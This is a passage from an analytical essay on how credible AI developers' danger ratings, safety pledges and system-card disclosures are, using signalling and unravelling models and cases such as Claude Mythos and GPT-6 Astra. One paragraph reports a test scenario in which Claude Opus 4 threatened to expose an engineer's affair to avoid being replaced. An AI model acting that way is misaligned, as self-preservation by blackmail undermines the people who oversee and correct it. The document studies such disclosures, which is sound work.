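In the second row, developers stop rating harmless models High once 20 of them have that rating. Readers then think a High rating is 50% likely to be true, so it brings in 80, half of 160, which is exactly what the safeguards cost the developer of a harmless model. If more developers bluffed, readers would believe the rating less and bluffing would lose money.

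The rating is fully informative if restrictions cost between 320 and 370. If they cost less, developers of harmless models begin to use the rating as advertising. If they cost more, developers of dangerous models don't disclose the danger, and a reader who sees no High ratings keeps the starting estimate of 20% that a model is dangerous. Real developers' gains and costs are unknown, so nobody can say which row describes the industry, but it is often clear which way they are changing. When investors become keener on powerful models and officials don't become stricter, a reader should trust a claim of danger less.

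### How the idea entered AI policy

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, brought costly signals into the debate about AI companies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published the report. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will harm the sender politically, financially or in reputation if the sender fails to follow through, and it distinguishes four kinds.

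A sender ties its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. It sinks costs by paying at the start, for example to build test facilities. It pays installment costs later and repeatedly, as with continuing verification of an AI system. It pays reducible costs up front, but these can shrink over time. CSET's example is investment in interpretable models.

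Under Spence's condition, each of these is a credible signal only if it would burden an insincere company more than a sincere one. A test facility costs the same to build whether or not the company means to act on the results, so building one is only weak evidence of that intention. A promise to publish every result would be more damaging to a company that expected bad ones.

The report contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Imbrie and colleagues thought the card worked poorly as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. According to a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI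 was boardroom power struggle*, this delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". The report classed the revenue Anthropic lost by waiting as an installment cost.

Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison angered its chief executive, Sam Altman. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI The Battle of the Board* quotes an email in which Altman complained that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". His complaint is close to Spence's reasoning, because readers pay more attention to criticism of a company from someone who has a stake in it and may lose a position by speaking, as Toner soon did.

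Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence than it first appears. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew how much a chatbot would earn, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up little. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that companies may view a signal's costs differently from governments. An official who counts only the lost sales could miss what the company gained in reputation, recruits or investment.

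Rosenstock analyses signals by how easily a sender can fake them. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator may leap high, which a slow or sick gazelle can't do convincingly. Poisonous frogs advertise with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have evolved bright colours too. A cost can protect a signal that would otherwise be easy to copy, as long as honest senders can bear it. Rosenstock argues that cost and difficulty of faking are two ways of describing the same thing, since both determine whether a false signal benefits its sender.

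For AI ratings, this suggests looking for the part of a publication that a harmless model couldn't have produced. Any developer can rate its model "High" in a system card if it accepts some inconvenience. Like the gazelle's leap, a working attack on current software is harder to fake, because the software's maker can confirm it.

### Warnings between rival laboratories

Other developers also read danger ratings. If one laboratory finds evidence that the next generation of models will be dangerous, it may want its rivals to slow down too, but they may suspect that it is exaggerating to hold them back. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyzes this suspicion using two competing laboratories, each with a private system that warns it of risk. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project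 and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The first result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Because the laboratories fear losing their place in the race, they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action.

A much simpler example, with invented figures, shows how such fear can work. Suppose a safety project costs a laboratory 10, and a laboratory that undertakes one alone also loses 40 by falling behind its rival. If the danger is real, a laboratory that has done nothing loses 100. Acting alone is worthwhile only if the laboratory thinks the danger is more than 50% likely, but the threshold falls to 10% if both act. A warning that convinces both that the danger is 30% likely will change nothing as long as each expects the other not to act.

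The second result is that a laboratory can destroy other laboratories' trust in the evidence it shares by selecting that evidence to make a warning look more severe. Suppose one test gives an alarming result for 50% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If a rival initially put the probability that a model is dangerous at 20%, an alarming result from a test chosen in advance would raise it to 56%. If the laboratory had instead run ten independent tests and shown only the most alarming result, the rival should expect to see an alarm for 99.9% of dangerous models and 65% of harmless ones, so the probability would rise only to 28%. The rival would be just as skeptical of a laboratory that had picked its one test in advance but couldn't prove it.

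The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rivals receiving it can almost verify the evidence themselves, but those rivals may soon discover the danger anyway. The laboratories furthest behind, which would learn the most from a warning, are the least able to check it. A trusted outside tester could check the evidence for them, but a laboratory that fully believes a warning may still be afraid to act alone.

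*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is similarly pessimistic about "warning shots", limited disasters that people expect to frighten developers into cooperating. In its model of a winner-takes-all race, a disaster makes the players think catastrophe is more likely but barely changes their reasons for racing, and it can even make them race faster. A warning shot helps only if it leads to something that changes the payoffs, such as legal liability. If an actual disaster would not slow the race by itself, a High rating in a system card probably won't either.

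### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution. It gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating a month later.

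These ratings required expensive safeguards, including monitoring systems that block some requests from legitimate biologists, but much of the expense comes from building the safeguards for the first time. In the earlier example, a High rating cost the developer of a harmless model 80. If the next release can reuse most of the work, the rating might cost 10, and caution alone would be enough reason to repeat it. The first High rating was therefore probably more informative than the later ones.

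The advertising motive is probably weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. Many customers will pay for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since defenders need the same skill as attackers, but few will pay more for one because it can troubleshoot work with viruses. A reader who suspects advertising therefore has more reason to doubt a cyber rating than a biological one based on equally good tests.

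GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity impresses both audiences. The rating led OpenAI to restrict what the public version would do, which presumably lost it some security customers. But OpenAI could still sell Astra for everything else, so it lost much less than it would have by withholding the model. A company that wanted to advertise might have accepted that loss.

The best reason to believe the rating is the testing behind it. Astra's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's challenges and its break-in to the official browser release in OpenAI's expert-led trial would both have been hard to produce with a weak model, although OpenAI reported the break-in itself. The earlier announcement that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical capabilities was much easier to make, since it would have been true of any model the company hadn't finished testing.

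OpenAI's November 2026 rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement is even easier to read as either a damaging admission or an advertisement, because the ability to speed up AI research both worries officials and attracts investors. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for an admission it could have avoided, but OpenAI deserves that credit only if the admission hurt it more than it helped. Anthropic's decision in the same month to keep Claude Mythos 5.2 below its CB-2 level raises the opposite concern. A developer would want officials to see a lower rating, and investors have little reason to mind one, because Anthropic can't sell the ability to help design novel weapons.

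### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't intend to release to the public. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic had concluded that the model was too good at cyber attacks for a broad release. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before other developers' models caught up.

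Critics saw Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos as a sales campaign. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out that the model's abilities weren't new. Anthropic had already announced that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws, and it now claimed that Mythos had found "thousands". Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered only solid progress. He also noted that Mythos's attack on the Firefox browser worked only with some security features turned off.

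Newport's other main argument was that small, cheap models could find the same flaws. He cited a report from the head of the AI company Hugging Face and an experiment by the security expert Stanislav Fort. As a reader commented under the article, these were the same experiment, run by Fort's company, AISLE, so Newport had counted one piece of evidence twice.

The comment also explained that the experiment is weak evidence because AISLE showed the small models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. AISLE described its results as an upper bound on what the small models would achieve without such help, but argued that well-designed software could narrow down the code for them.

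In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus said the danger was probably overstated, but credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint". He endorsed a friend's comment that outsiders can't tell real concern from fear used as marketing, and concluded that governments should oversee releases.

Anthropic's defenders replied that a company doesn't usually advertise a product by refusing to sell it. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion in April, so selling its best model could have brought in a great deal of money.

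But Anthropic was short of computing capacity and may not have been able to serve many more customers, which would lower the cost of withholding Mythos. Suppose the company had 100 units of capacity, all used by older models that earned 10 per unit. If Mythos would have earned 12 per unit, switching all the capacity to it would have raised revenue from 1,000 to 1,200, so withholding it would have cost 200, not 1,200. If Mythos needed so much computing power that it would have earned only 9 per unit, withholding it would have cost nothing.

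A shortage of capacity makes Project Glasswing look more expensive, however. The project included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and partners using free credits displace paying customers when capacity is short. If Anthropic had capacity to spare, the credits cost it little, but it could have earned more from a general release. Anthropic gave something up either way, but the credits alone are a small sacrifice, since $100 million was little more than one day's revenue at the April rate.

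The argument about revenue can't settle whether Mythos was dangerous, because a developer with a weak model would lose less by withholding it. The claim needed independent tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran some.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, models had to break into systems and retrieve hidden pieces of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

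The three complete attacks are limited evidence that Mythos is more able than Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally able and three successes fell at random among their 20 attempts, all three would go to Mythos about 11% of the time. The gap in average steps is better evidence because it uses every attempt. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By the same calculation, chance would produce such a difference from Opus 4.6 only about 0.5% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which the April version had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

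In AISI's April tests, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This is a serious capability, but considerably less than the power to hack "any major infrastructure system" that the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman feared in a column Newport quotes.

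In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed these tests alongside other public evidence. It distinguished finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it, two skills that the public debate had often mixed up.

One index combines about 15 benchmarks to measure how well models build attacks. On this index, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to its partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some critics had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos, or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The index isn't fully independent of the developers, since it includes some results that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their own models,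 but AISI's tests support the same conclusion.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But the organisations also had far more money to spend on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked thoroughly, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer of curl saw no sign that Mythos was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos may be better mainly at judging which flaws matter and at avoiding false alarms.

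Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills, and its warning was well supported on one and uncertain on the other. Readers could judge the warning without knowing Anthropic's motive, which Marcus is right that they couldn't see. A warning can be accurate and also be good advertising, and AISI's results would support the same conclusions whatever Anthropic had hoped to gain. Rosenstock warns that a developer can make a self-interested claim look neutral by passing it through academic or government channels. The AISI report deserves more weight than such a claim because the institute ran its own tests and published their limits.

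Anthropic's restraint ended in June, when it released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at cyber tasks. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, complained that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the supposedly dangerous technology to anyone who would pay. He compared Mythos to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI said in February 2019 was too dangerous to release in full, then released in full that November.

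The later sale doesn't reveal much about the original motive, since the company would eventually release the model whether it had been waiting for adequate guardrails or only wanted attention first. The quality of the guardrails would be better evidence, because good ones are expensive and outsiders can test them by trying to get around them.

How much a safeguard reveals about a developer's concern for safety also depends on whom it burdens. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) highlights an example from the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had made Claude less helpful with building frontier AI models, on the grounds that such help could speed up AI development. Anthropic's rules already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so this safeguard largely burdens its rivals. It may well reduce risk, but it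 is poor evidence of concern about safety, because a company with no interest in safety would also have been happy to adopt it.

### Costs that a developer can cancel

A company can also signal caution by promising to bear a cost later, which CSET calls "tying hands." For years Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for severe risks, included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge, and under the rewritten policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* linked the change to an accelerating race between developers.

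Suppose a developer can pledge to pause if necessary, a pause would cost it 200, and there is a 30% chance of needing one. The pledge has an expected cost of 60 for a careless developer, which would otherwise carry on. It costs a careful developer nothing extra, because that developer would pause anyway. If a reputation for caution is worth 50, only the careful developer makes the pledge, so readers can trust it.

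Now suppose that either developer can cancel the pledge at any time, and that the resulting criticism would cost it 20. If keeping the pledge would mean losing 200, the careless developer will cancel. Its expected cost of making the pledge falls from 60 to 6, well below the gain of 50, so careless developers start making the pledge too. Readers should therefore judge a pledge by how much it would cost the developer to break it, even if keeping it would be expensive.

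The cancellation shows that the consequences of breaking the pledge weren't severe enough to deter Anthropic, and readers should take that into account when they judge its remaining promises and similar promises from other developers. It doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere when it made the pledge, because a careful developer might also cancel one if it came to believe that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

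Readers who inferred a policy of restraint from the delayed release that CSET praised may also have seen a promise that Anthropic never made. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it later released models that did. But in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 LessWrong discussion, a commenter reports asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art and being told that it had none.

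Developers will probably also be more tempted to cancel a pledge to pause as their models become more valuable. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company, who thought that voluntary rules would work only until developers came close to human-level AI, when competitive pressure would override them. In the example, if the loss from pausing rose to 2,000 and the penalty for breaking the pledge stayed at 20, even a developer that had meant to keep its word would find it hard to do so.

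A company can't cancel a cost this way once it has paid it. Around the time of the policy change, Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Atlas Daily reports that the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours later. Anthropic lost business that a less committed company would have kept. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue to keep its limits on military use, but has little bearing on whether its danger ratings are accurate.

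## What developers leave out, and what readers can infer from silence

A developer can also influence readers by leaving out a test, the conditions behind a score or the whole system card. According to an argument economists call unravelling, hiding a bad result gains nothing, because readers will assume the worst about whatever they aren't told. AI evaluations often don't meet the conditions for this argument, so silence about a model is usually weaker evidence than the theory predicts.

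### Why silence should look like bad news

In a hypothetical case, ten developers have each run the same safety test, and their models scored 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Readers know that every developer has a score, but not which score each one got. Developers can withhold their scores, but any score they publish must be true.

If none of the ten developers published, readers would expect any given model to have scored 55, the average. The five developers with scores of 60 or more would do better by publishing. Readers would then know that the unpublished scores were 50 or less and averaged 30, so the developers with 40 and 50 would publish too. The average for the remaining three would be 20, so the developer with 30 would publish. That would lower the average to 15, so the developer with 20 would publish as well. Only the developer with 10 gains nothing by publishing, and readers can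 work out its score anyway.

The argument holds even without competition between developers. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a single seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller gives no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could truthfully have promised "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, the box contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model resisted 95% of attacks has no reason to write only that it resisted most of them.

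Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport them. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to report everything.

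Readers can infer a bad result from an AI developer's silence only if several conditions hold. The developer must have the result, be able to prove it, and lose little by publishing it. Readers must notice when a result is missing, and everyone must agree which results are good news.

### Proof, cost and attention

Grossman's argument assumes that buyers can check the seller's statements for free after the sale. Scores on private tests don't meet this condition, and neither do vague claims such as "adequate safeguards" or, in Grossman's example, a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that the argument also depends on laws against fraud strong enough to keep sellers truthful.

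Buyers who can't check a product's quality can look at its warranty instead. Few buyers can judge how well a car is built, but all of them can see whether it breaks down, so a seller who won't cover breakdowns reveals doubts about the car. An AI developer could similarly offer refunds if its model failed at ordinary office work. A warranty against helping someone build a weapon would be much weaker evidence of safety, because the developer might be unable to pay for the harm and investigators might never trace it to the model.

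Publishing an evaluation also costs a developer more than labelling a box. Suppose a model's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each developer knows its model's quality and wants readers to estimate it as high as possible. Developers will then withhold every result below twice the cost of publishing. If publishing costs 0.1 on the same scale, for example, they will withhold results below 0.2. Readers will expect a silent developer's model to have a quality of 0.1, and a developer with a result of 0.2 would do equally well by publishing, because 0.2 minus the cost is also 0.1.

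Readers give every developer a reason to stay silent when they criticize candid developers more than silent ones. Anthropic's 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, described a fictional scenario in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model frequently threatened to expose the affair. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reported a backlash on social media and feared that other companies would respond by revealing less.

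Many readers also don't know what a system card ought to contain. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, found that a seller is less likely to disclose a product's possible bad effects when more of its customers are unaware of them. A simplified example shows why. Publishing is now free and every developer has a result, but half of readers don't notice when a result is missing and keep their estimate at 1/2. Developers will withhold the lowest third of results. Attentive readers then estimate a silent developer's model at 1/6 and inattentive readers at 1/2, an average of 1/3, so only developers with results above 1/3 gain by publishing.

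McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. Patients took Vioxx during that time, so they presumably did not assume the worst from the missing data.

### When a high score is both good and bad news

The unravelling argument is hardest to apply to dangerous capabilities, because readers don't agree on which results are good. Milgrom defines one result as more favourable than another if it leads to higher estimates of some quantity, whatever the reader believed beforehand. In terms of likelihood ratios, the more favourable result favours the higher of any two levels of the quantity more strongly. A result can therefore be favourable only with respect to a particular quantity. For example, a high score for troubleshooting virus experiments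 is favourable with respect to a model's ability but unfavourable with respect to its safety.

Now let the number between 0 and 1 be a score on a danger test. Half of all developers want to look capable, perhaps because they are raising money, and the other half want to look safe. Every developer has a score, but readers can't tell what any developer wants. Those that want to look capable publish scores above 0.5 and hide the rest, and those that want to look safe do the opposite. Half of all developers stay silent, and their average score is 0.5. Readers would have guessed that before anyone published, so they learn nothing about the average from silence, even though every silent developer is hiding something. If 80% of developers wanted to look capable, readers should estimate a silent developer's score at 0.33, well above the zero that full unravelling would imply.

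The same problem affects vague statements. Anthropic's Opus 4 card reported that the model did generally better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated computer networks, but gave no figures. Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of the three. If both assumed the worst, a buyer would conclude that Opus 4 was barely better, and an official would conclude that it could break into all three.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, although the experts took a harder version of one test. Including the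 comparison would have made the model look more capable but less safe, so Google DeepMind may have had motives both to include it and to leave it out. It may also have overlooked the comparison. The omission is therefore poor evidence of what the company wanted to hide.

Missing detail is sometimes a sign of danger. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, its testers may choose to publish only high-level information, such as the overall level of risk. Some experts the forum consulted would demand more openness than usual from a developer that claims its model lacks a capability.

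Suppose developers who follow this advice withhold details for 80% of dangerous models and carelessly omit the same details for 20% of harmless ones. If 20 of 100 models are dangerous, 16 dangerous and 16 harmless models will have no published details. A reader who finds the details missing should then raise their probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 50%. A reader who didn't know about the policy might assume the developer was just careless.

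### When readers can't tell whether a result exists

A developer may be silent about a test because it never ran it, not because it is hiding the result. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), by the accounting theorist Ronald Dye, models this possibility for company disclosures. In the model, a manager may or may not have received some information, and one who hasn't can't prove that to investors.

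To apply the model to AI, let the quality q of a developer's AI model again be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer has an exact result with probability p, can publish it for free, and again wants readers' estimate of q to be as high as possible. Let t be readers' estimate of q when the developer publishes nothing. A developer that has a result will publish it if it is above t and keep quiet if it is below t.

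Two groups are therefore silent. Developers without a result make up a share 1 − p of the total, and their models have an average quality of 1/2. Developers with a result below t make up a share pt, and their models average t/2. Readers' estimate must equal the average for both groups together:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

If the developer has a 50% chance of having a result, this simplifies to

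t² + 2t − 1 = 0, which gives t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41

Of 100 developers, about 29 publish a result, 21 hide one and 50 have none to publish. When a developer publishes nothing, a reader should lower the estimate for its model from 0.5 to 0.41, a much smaller change than unravelling would suggest. A reader who ignored the silent developers and took the published results as typical would make a larger mistake, because those results average 0.71 and would lead the reader to greatly overestimate the average model.

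For any value of p, the cut-off is

t = √(1 − p) / [1 + √(1 − p)]

| Chance that the developer has a result | Results withheld | Share of developers that are silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.47 | 89% | 11% |
| 50% | below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | below 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | none | 0% | none are silent |

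As developers become more likely to have run a test, silence becomes rarer and looks worse. But even when 90% of developers have a result, those with the lowest 24% of results can still stay silent, because readers can't tell them apart from the developers that have no result.

A developer can also hide a bad result by staying silent if the test might have been inconclusive. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose test shows low quality says nothing, and buyers can't distinguish this seller from one whose test was inconclusive. AI tests are often inconclusive, for instance when a model refuses many of the questions or when a test has become so easy that it no longer separates strong models, so an inconclusive test is a plausible explanation for a developer's silence.

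Readers can judge an omission by how likely it is that the developer has the missing result. If a company has published a particular test for its last five models and omits it for the sixth, it very probably ran the test again, or at least knew why it didn't. That omission is more suspicious than a similar gap in a small company's first report. A developer can remove the doubt by announcing its tests before running them, which commits it to explaining any it leaves out of the report.

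### What system cards leave out

Reuel and colleagues examined published results for 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. About 94% omitted the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and about 96% omitted the maximum answer length. None of the results for tests of AI agents gave the plan or the limits of the evaluation.

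Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained 0.0%. The audit collects results through automated converters, so it may miss settings that a developer mentions only in the text of a system card. Even so, the comparison reflects poorly on developers, who know these settings and could easily publish them.

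If 94% of all results omit the temperature setting, its absence is only weak evidence that a particular developer has something to hide, since the developer may never have considered including it. The omission still makes every affected score harder to interpret. Companies also leave out information beyond test settings. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of what AI companies disclose about their models and their business, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though its criteria also changed.

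McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and proposed STREAM, a standard for what reports on chemical and biological benchmarks should contain. Its 28 criteria cover the threat the test relates to, how testers built and graded the test, how they drew out the model's abilities, the scores, a comparison with a human or other baseline, and the reasoning from the scores to a conclusion. The criteria apply only to the reporting, so a bad test could still earn a high grade if the report describes it fully.

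Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from the spring of 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, but OpenAI at least partly met only 11 of 20 relevant criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. The grading required judgement, but two of the researchers scored most tests separately, and each company had a chance to object.

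The three developers left out different information. For a virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted across all tests, 16 were partly met by at least one report, so a developer could improve its reporting considerably by copying its rivals. A security risk can't explain why a developer left out a detail that a rival published without apparent harm.

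None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a clear statement of which results would have changed its conclusion. An example would have been especially useful for Anthropic's private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, because without one readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult project.

Details of the testing method can change a result substantially. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. When the test's creators later used a harder version, in which the model had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed that it used the single-answer format, but not that this format might be too easy to show improvement. The number of attempts also matters. Google DeepMind raised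 its model's score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing several attempts instead of one.

A developer can also publish every score without explaining its conclusion. In the o3 report, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but kept o3 below its High threshold. o3 matched or beat experts on three of the four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI didn't explain why these results left o3 below High or what would have put it above. It has since improved on this by publishing indicative thresholds, as in the GPT-6 Astra card.

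### Results before and after safeguards

Developers often report how a model behaves with its safeguards or without them, but not both. Tests without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model, while tests with them show how often the released product refuses. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed the reports of six developers and found detailed results of both kinds only from OpenAI, for o1.

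Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but did not specify how often they still refused. Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta published one sentence on chemical and biological risks for Llama 3.1, saying it had detected no meaningful benefit to malicious users. DeepSeek published no safety tests for its V3 model, and Alibaba published only a brief check of how often its Qwen2 model complied with harmful requests.

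Bowen and colleagues tested four released models to show why both results matter. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused, and used 39 openly dangerous questions adapted from the same set to measure compliance. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous questions and o1 with only 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about as often as o1 but scored lower on knowledge, at 55% and 45% respectively.

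A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought GPT-4o and o1 equally risky, and a reader who saw only the refusals would have thought o1 as safe as Gemini. The test has 39 questions, so the difference between 10% and 15% is two answers, which is too few to rank the three more cautious models. But the gap between them and GPT-4o is much too large to be due to chance.

How readers should interpret an omission also depends on which result is missing. A developer that reports only refusals may be hiding a dangerous capability. If it reports only that the model's capability is low, it may have seen no need to test the safeguards, because a model that can't help an attacker is safe even if it tries to help. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should test the safeguards anyway, since later, more capable models will depend on them.

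### Late reports and the reasons developers give

Some models have come out with no report. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model wasn't "frontier" and didn't need one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", according to Goldman.

If OpenAI's explanation was right, OpenAI had less reason to run a full set of danger tests on GPT-4.1, and silence was weak evidence of a bad result. Readers could partly check the explanation by comparing GPT-4.1 with models that OpenAI had already tested and released. A late report is harder to interpret. On the day of release, the developer may still be writing up its tests, but after several weeks it almost certainly has results. In Dye's disclosure model, if the chance that a result exists rises from 50%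 to 90%, a reader's estimate of a silent developer's AI model should fall from 0.41 to 0.24. After using the AI model for several weeks, customers may have stopped looking for the report.

Developers sometimes omit information innocently, because their work is rushed. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, often with several teams testing at once. Developers also have reasons to withhold information on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a detailed report could teach attackers something or draw their attention to a weakness. Under its guidelines, developers would keep specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets almost entirely secret, and would share full descriptions of threats and testing methods only with trusted experts and government agencies. Some of this material, such as a company's own benchmarks,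 is also commercially valuable.

Many of the experts the forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had enhanced a model for testing, but the forum's members didn't agree enough to recommend it. When a developer leaves these methods out, readers therefore can't easily tell whether it is protecting the public, protecting its methods or hiding a half-hearted test.

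A developer's stated reason for leaving out information is more convincing when it applies to the specific information missing. Security may justify removing a virus's name from a question, but it can't justify omitting the number of questions or the margin of error. It also can't explain why the reports that Reed and colleagues studied included no example questions, because the forum recommends publishing one with the hazardous details removed.

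When information really is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers would not see the details, but they would know that the details existed and that somebody outside the company had checked them.

### How a duty to publish changes the meaning of silence

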